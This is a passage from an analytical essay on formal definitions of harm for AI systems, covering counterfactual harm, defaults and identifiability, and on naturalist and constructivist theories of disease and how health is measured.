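The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he had already died of a heart attack. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so H2 is true. H1 is also true if the default is being alive. Batman's decision to keep the golf clubs meets H2 but not H1, because Robin has no reason to expect clubs, so the default is that he gets none. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, the default would be higher and the decision would harm him. Beckers and colleagues make a similar point about tips. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

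Richens and colleagues reach the same verdicts on such cases by different means. In the golf clubs case, they make keeping the clubs the default action. For pre-emption, they use path-specific harm, which counts only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. If one thief robs a man just before another would have, they ignore the first theft's effect on the second thief and count only the direct harm of the robbery.

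### The autonomous car

Beckers and colleagues apply their conditions to an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The two will collide in 8 seconds. The autonomous car could alert its driver, Bob, but drivers get 10 seconds to take control, so the software steers into the safety fence instead, which injures Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. Bob claims that his car harmed him and that, with a warning, he could have swerved around the stationary car.

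In the manufacturer's model, C is 1 if there is a stationary car ahead. F is 1 if the software steers into the fence and 0 if it does nothing. FH is 1 if Bob's car hits the fence, and CH is 1 if it hits the stationary car. O is the outcome for Bob and also his utility. The equations are:

- F = C
- FH = F
- CH = 1 if C = 1 and FH = 0; otherwise CH = 0
- O = 0.5 if FH = 1; O = 0 if CH = 1 and FH = 0; O = 1 if both are 0

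In the actual case, C, F and FH are 1, CH is 0 and O is 0.5. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, d is 1 and H1 is true. To test H2, we hold CH at its actual value of 0 and change F to 0. Bob's car now hits nothing, so O is 1. Steering into the fence rather than doing nothing therefore caused a minor injury rather than none, and the car harmed Bob.

To test H3, we change F to 0 again but hold nothing fixed. Bob's car then hits the stationary car, and O is 0. The actual outcome was better, so H3 is false and his car did not strictly harm him. The manufacturer can accept that its software harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified.

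Bob would use a different model, in which F can also be 2, meaning that the car alerts him. If he is right about his driving, setting F to 2 gives O = 1 with nothing held fixed. All three conditions are then true, and the car strictly harmed him. The remaining disagreement is over whether an alert was a real option and whether Bob would have avoided the crash, both of which a court could investigate.

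The finding of ordinary harm is less convincing than the finding of strict harm, because it depends on imagining that the car drives straight at an obstacle without hitting it. As Beckers and colleagues acknowledge, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg deny that there is any harm in an almost identical case. Counterfactual harm here also depends on the choice of default. It is 0 if the default is to do nothing, and 0.5 if the default is to alert Bob and he would then have avoided the crash.

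### The dispute between the two teams

Each team has criticised the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' formula, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. In their example, a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. But if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the formula gives a harm of zero.

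Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, and that using it doesn't imply moral approval. To find out whether the medicine harmed the patient, we should compare it with no treatment, which gives a harm greater than zero. To judge a doctor who neglected a patient, we should compare the neglect with standard care. This answers the objection, but it means that whether the doctor harmed the patient depends on which comparison we choose.

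They argue that a default utility also causes problems. Suppose that Bob has $1, Alice steals $100 through his credit card, and Eve then gives him $100. Bob ends up with as much as he had before. If that is the default, H1 is false and the theft did not harm him. To count the theft as a harm of $100, we would have to set the default at $101 or more, and higher if Alice had stolen more, so the default would depend on the size of the theft it is meant to assess.

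In another of their examples, a soldier is drowning and an officer could swim out to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. Yet if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire and imagine a rescue, the soldier lives, so H1 and H2 imply that the officer harmed him. H3 does not help, because the soldier would also have died if the officer had attempted a rescue. This is the best of their counterexamples, because holding a fact fixed also gives the right answer about Batman's heart attack.

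Path-specific harm avoids this result only because the person who builds the model decides which paths to count. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the answer, and ask for a principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues respond with two stories that have the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals $1 from a man and so prevents a more skilful thief from taking $2. In the other, a woman shoots a captive from a distance to spare him death by torture. Most people would say that the thief harmed the man, but fewer would say that the woman harmed the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm and total harm are different quantities, and that we have to specify which one we mean. They don't answer the objection, because they give no rule for deciding.

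The teams also disagree about how practical H2 is to compute. To apply it, a program may have to check every alternative event together with every set of variables that it could hold fixed. In the worst case, the time this takes probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Richens and colleagues point out that the definition cannot handle even their aripiprazole model, in which the dose can take any value. Beckers and colleagues expect most models of harm to be small enough for a program to check every possibility, and note that the but-for test, which takes much less computation, is often sufficient. Their response seems reasonable for a court examining a single crash, but less reassuring for software that has to choose among thousands of actions in real time.

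### Amounts of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extended their definition from whether an event causes harm to how much. If an event caused o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where u is utility, and the harm overall is the largest such figure for any alternative. Suppose that a customary tip is $20, that each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter, and that Alice has only $5 with her. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because $5 was the most she could have given. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although a tip of $30 would maximise the waiter's utility.

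They used this definition to reassess the two treatments, with a cure as the default, and found that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. All the deaths under treatment 2 count as harm, because the treatment killed those patients before the disease could. Under treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and four in five of them (16% of all patients) would have survived on treatment 2. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did, so their deaths don't count.

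Beckers and colleagues argue against using no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treats nobody would then count as harming nobody. Their own definition implies that leaving every patient untreated would harm 46% of them, since that many would die but could have survived on one treatment or the other. The criticism applies to anyone who tries only to minimise counterfactual harm. It is weaker against harm-penalised utility, which ranks no treatment above treatment 2 only when λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues object that it is odd to say treatment 1 harms 16% of patients when nobody is worse off for having received it. Medicine normally compares a drug with a placebo, and a drug less effective than its rival is less beneficial rather than harmful.

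The choice of default can also reverse a decision. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable with a utility of 0.5, while surgery would restore her to full health, with a utility of 1, but has a 2% chance of killing her, with a utility of 0. If the default is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.02. If the default is instead 0.5, because she has become used to the medicine, the medicine causes no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.01. An agent that minimises harm would choose surgery in the first case and the medicine in the second.

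Adding up harm across people raises further problems. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. They claim that a harm-based approach forbids this, because killing him harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. But leaving him alone harms nobody only if the default is that the five patients die. If the default is that they stay alive, leaving him alone harms all five. To protect minorities, Beckers and colleagues also propose adding a penalty to the total when a policy harms an identifiable group much more than it harms people on average.

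Beckers and colleagues also adjust probabilities. In one example, driving at 80% of the speed limit cuts a driverless car's risk of a fatal crash from one in a million trips to one in two million. With the utilities they assign, the slower speed has the higher expected utility, but most people prefer the faster one. They reproduce this preference by giving very small probabilities a weight of zero. This may describe how people think about driving, but it isn't clear that a definition of harm should copy it, because those rare crashes still kill people. Beckers and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how far to follow people's actual attitudes.

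### Harm that data cannot identify

Both definitions require facts about individuals that no experiment can observe directly. A trial might find that 50% of patients survive without a treatment and 80% survive with it. It can't show how many of the 20% who died on the treatment would have lived without it, because no patient both takes the treatment and goes without it. Statisticians say such a quantity is not identifiable from the data.

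The data do limit how much harm a treatment could be causing. The proportion of patients who die on a treatment but would have lived without it can't exceed the proportion who die on it, or the proportion who would recover without it. For both imaginary treatments, the upper limit is 20% and the lower limit is zero. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when the causal model is unknown. This ensures that an agent is at least as cautious as its designers intended, but it rates the two treatments as equally harmful. Another common shortcut is to assume that a patient's outcome with a treatment is statistically independent of her outcome without it. The estimated harm is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for both treatments, which is correct for treatment 2 and wrong for treatment 1. To tell them apart, we need to know how they work. Observational records can sometimes narrow the range between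 the limits.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues describe a debate about this kind of harm in precision medicine, which tries to fit treatment to the individual patient. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that doctors should consider the probability that a treatment kills someone who would otherwise have lived, and give it more weight than the probability that it saves someone who would otherwise have died. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual rule of treating if the average effect is positive, and Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud agree.

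Identifiability is a good practical reason to prefer the usual rule. The usual rule requires only the difference between two survival rates, which a trial measures. Mueller and Pearl's rule requires a probability that a trial can only put bounds on. But the usual rule rates the two imaginary treatments equally, and if doctors learned from the biology of the disease that treatment 2 kills robust patients, it would be strange for them to ignore that.

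There is a similar limit to what we can learn about an AI system from its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a system that acts as if it had a causal model of the world. The paper proves that behaviour alone cannot establish how much harm this model predicts from the system's actions, although it can place bounds on it. The predicted harm may differ from the harm that the system does.

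Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned the effects of both. Its developers then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. The researchers construct two causal models that fit all the system's past behaviour equally well. The first treatment is better for the new patients under one model and worse under the other. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the observations show only that the system rates the second treatment somewhere between 0.4 below the first and 0.8 above it. So a system's harmless behaviour in testing may not show how it weighs harm elsewhere.

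### The utility function and the default

Both teams assume that someone has supplied a utility function. Richens and colleagues take it from the person affected. Beckers and colleagues usually do too, but they allow exceptions. If a parent refuses a child ice cream, for example, we might use the parent's view of what is good for the child. In medicine, the utilities could come from scales that score states of health. Neither formula includes a way to check the utility function for mistakes, so an agent with the wrong one would try to avoid the wrong outcomes.

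Neither team offers a general method for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave it to the practitioner, who chooses it as a statistician chooses a control treatment for a trial. Beckers and colleagues write that reasonable people can disagree about the default, and that disputes over whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may be about which default to use. In one of their examples, Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and accidentally breaks Betty's arm. Veronica harmed Betty if the default is a rescue without injury and such a rescue was possible, but not if the default is drowning.

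The care-home assistant faces the same choice. The resident's walk in the garden had an expected utility of 7.8, with 10 for a safe walk and −100 for the one in fifty that ends in a fall. Staying in her chair had a utility of 0. Suppose the assistant maximises harm-penalised utility with a λ of 5. If the default is the chair, a walk has an expected harm of 0.02 × 100 = 2 and scores 7.8 − 5 × 2 = −2.2, so the assistant keeps her in the chair. If the default is her usual walk, staying in has an expected harm of 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 and scores −49, while the walk scores 7.8. The assistant then encourages her to go out, although her preferences and her risk of falling haven't changed.

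## Whether disease and health can be defined without values

The formulas for harm need a utility function and a default, and neither team of researchers offers a general way to choose them. Health might supply both. If biology alone determined what a healthy body is like, a designer could make that state the default and count departures from it as harm, without asking anyone what they value. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. Naturalists about disease think biological facts determine what counts as dysfunction, meaning the failure of a part of the body or mind to do what it normally does. Constructivists about disease think human values determine which bodily conditions count as abnormal.

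### The biostatistical theory

The most influential naturalist theory is Christopher Boorse's. Medicine traditionally treats health as the absence of disease, but this is circular if disease is defined as anything inconsistent with health. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) tried to avoid the circularity with a definition of disease that mentions neither value nor harm. He later named it the biostatistical theory.

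1. The parts of an organism have functions. A part's function is its typical contribution to the organism's survival and reproduction.
2. What is typical depends on a reference class, which is an age group of one sex of a species, such as girls aged seven to nine.
3. A part is normal if it is ready to perform each of its functions with at least the efficiency that is typical of the reference class.
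4. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below that level.

Therefore biology can establish whether someone has a disease, and so whether she is healthy, without any judgement about what is good or bad.

Thorell (2023), in *Health and Disease*, applies the theory to Anna, a forty-year-old woman with a heart valve that doesn't close properly. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is what typically keeps people alive. Most women her age have hearts that pump more efficiently than Anna's, so by this theory her heart is diseased. The comparison doesn't depend on how she feels or on whether a surgeon ought to operate.

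The theory requires readiness, so a diabetic who keeps well by injecting insulin still has a disease, and so does a haemophiliac who never gets cut. It requires only what is typical, and no human body makes vitamin C, so being unable to make it is not a disease. Boorse also uses "disease" more broadly than most of us do, to include birth defects, broken bones and gunshot wounds. He points out that if injuries didn't count, someone who died of one could still count as perfectly healthy.

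Definitions based on value do not fit the standard medical list of diseases well. Shortness can spoil a person's life more than a minor allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. Cowpox is a disease even though catching it could save your life in a smallpox epidemic. Doctors prescribe contraceptives and perform abortions without thinking that fertility or pregnancy is a disease. Biologists study the diseases of fruit flies without assuming that healthy flies are good for anyone.

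Calling someone ill does involve values. *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness* (Boorse, 1975) describes an illness as a disease serious enough to be incapacitating and undesirable, which entitles the person to special treatment and makes her less accountable for what she does. A single dental cavity is a disease but not an illness, because it isn't serious enough to excuse someone from work.

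Even if the theory is correct, it can't define harm by itself. An AI system that aimed only to eliminate disease would treat athlete's foot and ignore the pain of childbirth, because childbirth is a normal process. Someone would still have to decide which conditions are harmful, whether or not they are diseases.

### Functions and reference classes

Premise 1 relies on a disputed account of what functions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* describes two rival accounts. On the first, a part's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. A part that arose as a by-product then has no function, so it can't malfunction, however much trouble it causes. Robert Cummins instead defines a part's function as what it contributes to the working of a larger system. Critics object that this makes functions depend on which workings we want to explain.

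Boorse concedes that biologists' interests partly determine which goals count. A heartbeat helps an animal, its species and its genes to survive. He chooses individual survival and reproduction because he finds those goals in physiology textbooks. In 1997 he answered the objection that this choice is itself a value judgement by saying that choosing wood over concrete for a house is evaluative, but that doesn't make "wood" an evaluative concept. In *A Second Rebuttal on Health* (2014), which answers nearly twenty years of criticism, he still defines a pathological condition as subnormal function of a part, relative to sex and age, and still calls the resulting notion of health value-free.

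The reply about wood is good. Once we define functions as contributions to survival and reproduction, it is a matter of fact whether a kidney contributes to them. But a designer who wants to prevent harm would need a reason to adopt survival and reproduction as goals rather than, say, freedom from pain, and physiology doesn't provide one.

Premise 2 is more vulnerable. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, considers a reference class made up only of very heavy drinkers. Damaged livers are typical in that class, so the theory would imply that the drinkers are healthy. Boorse can't exclude the class on the grounds that its members are diseased, because he needs reference classes to define disease.

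Boorse describes a proper reference class as a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design. Kingma argues that none of these words separates proper reference classes from improper ones. Down's syndrome and being male both occur in nature and have a genetic basis. People with the same genetic syndrome can be remarkably uniform. "Design" might refer to traits that natural selection maintains, but selection also maintains sickle-cell anaemia. Excluding any class whose defining trait shortens life would also exclude men, who die younger than women in nearly every society. Kingma concludes that facts determine both that she is a woman and that she is short-sighted, but no fact makes "women" a proper reference class and "short-sighted people" an improper one.

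*Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (Binney, 2022) reports Boorse's reply that the objection is of no concern because there are no examples of clinicians choosing other reference classes. Binney thinks the problem is real, and osteoporosis is a difficult case for Boorse. Doctors diagnose it in an elderly woman by comparing her bones with those of young adults. Premise 2 requires comparing her with other women her age, and by that standard her fragile bones might be normal. When doctors assess bone density in children, they may also take puberty and body size into account. Doctors seem to choose whichever comparison is useful for the patient.

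Kingma later raised a related problem about premise 3. Liver damage is the normal response to a paracetamol overdose, so if we judge a liver by how livers typically behave in the same situation, the damaged liver counts as healthy. If we ignore the situation, an empty gut counts as diseased because it isn't digesting anything. Daniel Hausman replies that we should judge an organ by what it is able to do. An empty gut could digest a meal, while a poisoned digestive system would handle one much less well than average. This reply deals with the overdose, but sleep is harder to explain because a sleeping person can't do much of what a waking person can, yet sleep isn't a disease.

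### Thresholds and common diseases

Premise 4 needs a threshold below which a function counts as abnormal. Boorse says we can set it only by convention, but he thinks its exact position seldom matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. Peter Schwartz calls the problem of where to set the threshold the line-drawing problem. It is most serious for conditions such as high blood pressure, where people differ by small degrees and no gap separates the normal from the abnormal.

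Suppose that everyone has 100 functions, which vary independently. If the lowest 2.5% of people on each function count as abnormal, a given person has a 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%, chance of being normal in every respect. If only the lowest 0.1% count, the chance is about 90%. Real functions don't vary independently, but the choice of cutoff could still decide whether nearly everyone has a disease or hardly anyone does. With a fixed percentage, a population also could not become healthier. If everyone's lungs improved by the same amount, the same people would still be in the lowest 2.5%.

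Doctors can avoid this by putting the threshold where the risk of illness or death rises, and Boorse suggests that they may set the limit for normal blood pressure this way. The size of the risk is a fact, but someone has to decide how much extra risk is too much. In a footnote, Boorse considers the suggestion that the threshold varies between functions for reasons of value. If so, he writes, disease might be value-laden in a "minimal" way, or we could keep the value-free concept and say that doctors have good reasons to treat some normal conditions. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, reads the theory as an account of how efficiently parts function that uses statistics only to pick out the healthy level. The theory still has to draw a line at some level, so the problem of where to draw it remains.

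Diseases that most people have are a problem for any definition based on what is typical. Almost everyone has some tooth decay, and hardened arteries are nearly as common. Boorse replies that each part has to function normally in its own location, so a cavity in a particular tooth is abnormal even if most people have a cavity somewhere. That doesn't help with damage that is the same in everyone, such as lung irritation from polluted air, so he added to his definition that a limitation on function is a disease if something in the environment causes it, even if everyone has it.

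The clause doesn't cover decline that comes from within. The theory therefore implies that no genetic disease can be universal and that normal ageing isn't a disease, although some medical authorities disagree. Boorse calls such cases anomalies and suggests that ageing may not fit the traditional conception of disease. If most women of ninety can barely climb stairs, a care home resident of that age who has the same difficulty counts as healthy by this definition, and an assistant that aimed only at health in this sense would have no reason to help her.

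### The case for constructivism

Constructivists think Boorse gets the order wrong. In their view, people first disapprove of a condition, then look for a bodily process that causes it, and then call that process abnormal. Psychiatry's history includes some terrible examples. In the nineteenth century, the American doctor Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who tried to escape had a disease, "drapetomania". Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia".

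A constructivist can accept every fact that medicine discovers. For example, obesity may well affect blood pressure and life expectancy. But the constructivist claims that researchers looked for those facts because people already disliked fatness, and that the researchers wanted to make a moral or aesthetic reaction look like a medical finding.

The objections to Boorse strengthen this case. Organisms vary, and biology doesn't determine which goals to use, which people to compare or how large a deficit must be to count as disease. If people make those choices according to what they care about, values affect even the judgment about Anna's heart, although nobody notices because everyone agrees. Rachel Cooper includes values in the definition. For her, a disease is a condition that is bad to have, that the person is unlucky to have, and that medicine could potentially treat. Anna's valve meets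 all three criteria, and we don't need a reference class to see why it matters.

Constructivists have more trouble explaining what makes a bad condition a medical one. Poverty and a lack of humour can both make someone's life worse, but neither is a disease. The bioethicist John Harris proposes an emergency-room test: a condition is a disorder if it makes someone worse off and hospital staff would be negligent not to remedy it when they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, taken literally, this would require staff to teach immigrants the local language. Shane Glackin denies that there is a problem, because he thinks we need only say that treating some conditions as medical is morally right. This is consistent, but Cartwright could have said the same about drapetomania. To show that he was wrong about medicine as well as about slavery, we have to point out that nothing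 was malfunctioning in the people he diagnosed.

Quill Kukla would define health purely in terms of social justice. Veit (2025) argues in *Health and Disease Concepts Cannot Be Grounded in Social Justice Alone* that this project is self-defeating. Such a definition also makes it hard to use health as evidence of injustice, since we would have to know what justice requires before we could say who was unhealthy.

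### The declassification of homosexuality

The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders in 1973, and both camps claim the decision as evidence. Constructivists point out that activists won the argument on moral grounds and that no new discovery prompted the change. On this reading, homosexuality was a disorder only because of people's values, and it stopped being one when those values changed. The psychiatrist Judd Marmor wrote at the time that calling homosexuality the result of disturbed development "really says nothing other than that you disapprove of the outcome".

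Naturalists reply that psychiatrists misapplied their own concept of disease. On this view, homosexuality never involved a dysfunction, and prejudice stopped doctors from seeing this. Any concept can be misapplied, so the mistake doesn't show that the concept of disease depends on values. Lawrie Reznek thinks the value judgement comes first, but he accepts that we could discover that homosexuality isn't a disease by learning that it develops through a normal psychological process. If a biological discovery can change whether we call a condition a disease, biology must be part of the concept.

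Kingma reports that Boorse, contrary to the usual naturalist account, defends the view that homosexuality is a disease, because it interferes with reproductive function that is typical of the reference class. He adds that this doesn't make it bad or mean that anyone should treat it. Kingma then imagines a rival theory that differs from Boorse's only by also dividing reference classes by sexual orientation. Homosexuality is healthy under this theory because it is normal in its class. Kingma argues that no fact determines which theory we should use, so Boorse's theory assumes rather than establishes that homosexuality is a disease.

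Kingma's argument is convincing, and the case also shows a practical danger. Boorse can say that his verdict is not a criticism of gay people, because he separates disease from what is bad. But an AI system instructed to reduce disease would ignore that distinction and treat their sexuality as something to eliminate.

### Harmful dysfunction

Jerome Wakefield combines the two views. In his 1992 account, a condition is a disorder if and only if it meets two conditions:

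- It causes some harm or loss of benefit to the person, by the standards of the person's culture.
- It results from the inability of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function, which Wakefield understands as the function that natural selection gave it.

The first condition excludes harmless abnormalities, and the second excludes drapetomania, because a wish to escape from slavery is not a malfunction. Schwartz (2014), in *Reframing the Disease Debate and Defending the Biostatistical Theory*, notes that the account would not count depression as a disease if the depression came from a mechanism that natural selection favoured in similar situations. Boorse and, more recently, Antoine Dussault object that plants get diseases, although it is unclear how anything could harm a plant in the sense that it harms a person.

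A designer can't combine this account with a definition of harm as loss of health. Together they would give:

- Harm is loss of health.
- Health is the absence of disorder.
- A disorder is a dysfunction that causes harm.

Suppose that a man is infertile, has no other dysfunction, and never wants children. His infertility is a disorder only if it harms him. It harms him only if it reduces his health, which it does only if it is a disorder. A program that tried to work out whether it is a disorder would therefore go round in a loop. We can consistently say that his infertility is both a disorder and harmful, or that it is neither, and nothing in the definitions favours either answer.

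We could avoid the circularity by defining health by dysfunction alone, as Boorse does, but then the man is unhealthy whatever he wants. Or we could define harm without mentioning health, for example as a loss of well-being. On a preference theory of well-being, the infertility doesn't harm him, so it isn't a disorder. Wakefield's wording avoids the circularity by appealing to the person's culture, but then the man might have a disorder in a country that expects everyone to have children and no longer have one after moving to a country that doesn't.

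### Between the two camps

Alex Broadbent observes that naturalists and their opponents disagree about two separate questions: whether facts about health involve values, and whether those facts exist independently of how people respond to the world. Naturalists usually hold that health facts are value-free and independent of us, and their opponents deny both claims. Thorell describes two further possibilities. William Stempsey and Leon Kass think that health facts involve values that exist independently of human minds. Broadbent explores the remaining combination, that health facts are value-free but depend on us.

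He compares health to colour. Wavelengths of light would exist even if nobody could see, but colour arises when light meets a visual system like ours. Similarly, people may be disposed to see certain bodily states as helping or hindering survival, without judging them to be good or bad. Cultures might differ somewhat in how they classify these states, as they do with colours, but agree about most cases. This is an attractive explanation of why doctors agree so often, but it is less helpful when they disagree, because then their dispositions differ too.

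Thorell defends a view she calls subjectively salient naturalism. She draws on Kingma's 2014 distinction between four places where values might enter: everyday talk about health, the core theoretical concept, the rule for applying the concept, and the justification for choosing that rule. Boorse's choice of age and sex as reference classes is part of such a rule. Thorell's view resembles naturalism, but she doesn't claim that the justification for the rule is value-free or that nature contains a single correct division between health and disease.

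This is close to what Kingma conceded to Boorse in 2007, when she accepted that his theory gives a value-free analysis once someone has fixed the reference classes. It is probably also enough for an AI objective. People can agree on a rule of this kind through a set procedure even if the rule isn't value-free. The designers would have to publish and defend their choices, and they couldn't claim that biology determined them.

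Further argument about the word "disease" probably won't make those choices unnecessary. Lemoine (2013), in *Defining disease beyond conceptual analysis*, points out that philosophers test their definitions against cases that everyone accepts, such as malaria. Several definitions can pass if their defenders make a few stipulations about awkward cases, so this test can't show whether naturalism or one of its rivals is right. Schwartz suggests treating the definitions as proposals about how to use the word in future. We can then judge each proposal by how well it suits a given purpose, and a definition that works for pathologists may work poorly for deciding what an AI should prevent.

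### Positive definitions of health

Many people think that health is more than the absence of disease. The 1948 constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) defines it as a state of "complete physical, mental and social well-being", not just freedom from disease or infirmity. The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt defines a healthy person as one who can reach her vital goals, which are those necessary and sufficient for her to be minimally happy. In a 2011 article in the *BMJ*, Machteld Huber and colleagues proposed replacing the WHO's definition with the ability to adapt and to manage one's own life when facing social, physical and emotional challenges.

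Consider Marek, a retired bus driver with diabetes. He injects insulin, sees his doctor twice a year and spends most afternoons at his allotment. He has been lonely since his divorce. Boorse's theory implies that Marek is unhealthy because of his diabetes, regardless of his loneliness. Under the WHO's definition, his loneliness would make him unhealthy even if he didn't have diabetes. Nordenfelt would probably call him healthy if he can do what he needs to do to be minimally happy. Huber and colleagues would also have reason to call him healthy, since he copes well with both problems.

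Huber and colleagues objected that the word "complete" would leave most people unhealthy most of the time, and that it is poorly suited to an age of chronic disease. Marek's case supports them. However, a definition based on coping can hide problems that a patient has learned to live with. If Marek got used to numbness in his feet, he might never mention it. Nordenfelt's definition has a similar weakness, because a person with very low ambitions can reach her goals easily. Kenneth Richman tries to fix this by appealing to the goals she would choose if fully informed and perfectly rational, but his definition is then hard to distinguish from a general theory of well-being.

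### Bounded and unbounded targets

The choice between these definitions matters more when a system optimises for health than when a doctor talks about it. Let eᵢ be the efficiency of a person's i-th function, and bᵢ the lower limit of the normal range for that function. One simple measure of her total dysfunction is

D = Σ max(0, bᵢ − eᵢ)

Suppose a resident's hip scores 6, where the lower limit is 8, and her lungs score 9, where the limit is 7. Her total dysfunction is 2. A treatment that raises the hip to 8 reduces her dysfunction to 0. The target is bounded because total dysfunction can't fall below 0, so the system has no incentive to raise the hip further, to 12.

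A system that maximised well-being would have no such stopping point. The WHO definition requires "complete" physical, mental and social well-being but doesn't specify when well-being is complete, and some friendship or mood could nearly always be better. Boorse made the same point about treating health as excellence of function. He saw no limit in principle to strength, intelligence or the new functions that someone might add to the human body, so on that view the idea of perfect health would no longer make sense.

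Boorse also noticed that improvements above the normal level can conflict. Treatments for a broken leg and for pneumonia both bring a patient closer to the same normal state. But nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that her body allows, so someone has to choose between them. He concluded that ideals of positive health are "not discoverable, but only advocable".

A bounded target can still depend on values. Nordenfelt's definition depends on what makes a person minimally happy, but it also sets a level that counts as enough. The sum above treats a point of hip function as equal to a point of lung function, which is a judgement about severity. A bounded target also doesn't guarantee restraint. If the normal limits follow the population average, the resident's score also improves when everyone else gets weaker. And because any function might fail tomorrow, an optimiser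 could go on spending money and restricting what people do to remove smaller and smaller risks. Absence of dysfunction is still the safer target, because a system that achieves it has no reason to redesign anyone.

### Harris's comparison with medicine

The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris argues that a science does not need a settled definition of its central concept. In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), he proposed a science of morality concerned with the well-being of conscious creatures. He answered the objection that nobody can define well-being precisely by saying that nobody can define health precisely either. Our standards of health may rise as people live longer, he argued, but nobody doubts the difference between being healthy and being dead, and medicine still makes progress.

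Germund Hesslow argues that the concept of disease is irrelevant to most clinical decisions, because doctors need to know only how to improve a patient's condition. He is right that medicine doesn't depend on a definition. A surgeon can repair a heart valve without knowing Boorse's theory of disease, and researchers could presumably learn a lot about loneliness without first deciding between hedonism and other theories of well-being.

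The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asked in a review how science could have shown that the right act is the one that most increases well-being. The physicist Sean Carroll said that well-being has no single definition and that there is no simple way to add it up across people. Harris answered that science can't prove that we should value health either, but that once we accept health as the aim of medicine, we can study how to promote it.

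This only partly answers Appiah. Any practical science needs an aim from outside itself, but the aim of medicine is much narrower than the aim of morality. Someone who agrees that medicine should promote health can still think that honesty or justice sometimes matters more. Accepting well-being as the aim of morality, however, already decides whether honesty or justice can matter more than well-being.

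Harris's comparison is also weaker as a reply to Carroll. Medicine can do without a definition of health mainly when a patient has an obvious dysfunction and wants help with it. The treatments then share a goal, and the patient can refuse them. A science of well-being would more often require choosing between different good lives, and Boorse thought the concept of health could not settle such choices. Hospitals that have to divide a budget between patients also need a way to compare benefits, and the scores health economists have built for this rest on explicit value judgments.

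Medicine's vagueness about disease has also caused harm. Cartwright and the psychiatrists who treated homosexuality as a disorder had no settled definition of disease, so they could easily mistake their disapproval for a diagnosis. Patients and activists could at least argue with those doctors, who could change their minds, but an optimiser with a fixed objective would keep applying whatever its designers had written, including their mistakes.

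## How health is measured

Blood pressure is one of the simplest measures of health. A cuff and gauge measure it in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), giving a higher figure for when the heart contracts and a lower one for when it rests. The measurement doesn't depend on the patient reporting how she feels. But diagnosing hypertension, or high blood pressure, also requires a cut-off, which depends on how much extra risk doctors think is acceptable.

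In November 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the main US cut-off from 140/90 to 130/80. Paul Muntner and colleagues applied the old and new definitions to the same national survey data, from 2011 to 2014. According to *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline*, they found that 31.9% of US adults had hypertension under the old definition and 45.6% under the new one. The proportion who should take drugs for it rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%. (The old guideline already recommended drugs for some people below its cut-off, such as those with diabetes.)

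The two organisations kept the 2017 criteria when they revised the guideline in August 2025. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) reports that 46.7% of adults have hypertension. If a health service had scored an AI system on the number of people with hypertension, the 2017 change would have raised that number by more than 40% without any change in anyone's blood pressure.

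### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another assessor uses it. If a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure three times in ten minutes, the readings will probably differ by a few points, and averaging them gives a more reliable result. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. If clinics make the patient nervous, all three readings may be higher than her usual blood pressure, and averaging them won't correct that. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about using language models as judges, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity.

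Researchers can check a blood pressure cuff against a more accurate instrument, but they have no such instrument for quality of life. They have to judge the validity of a quality-of-life questionnaire indirectly, for example by whether people with more severe illnesses get worse scores.

### Ordinal and interval scales

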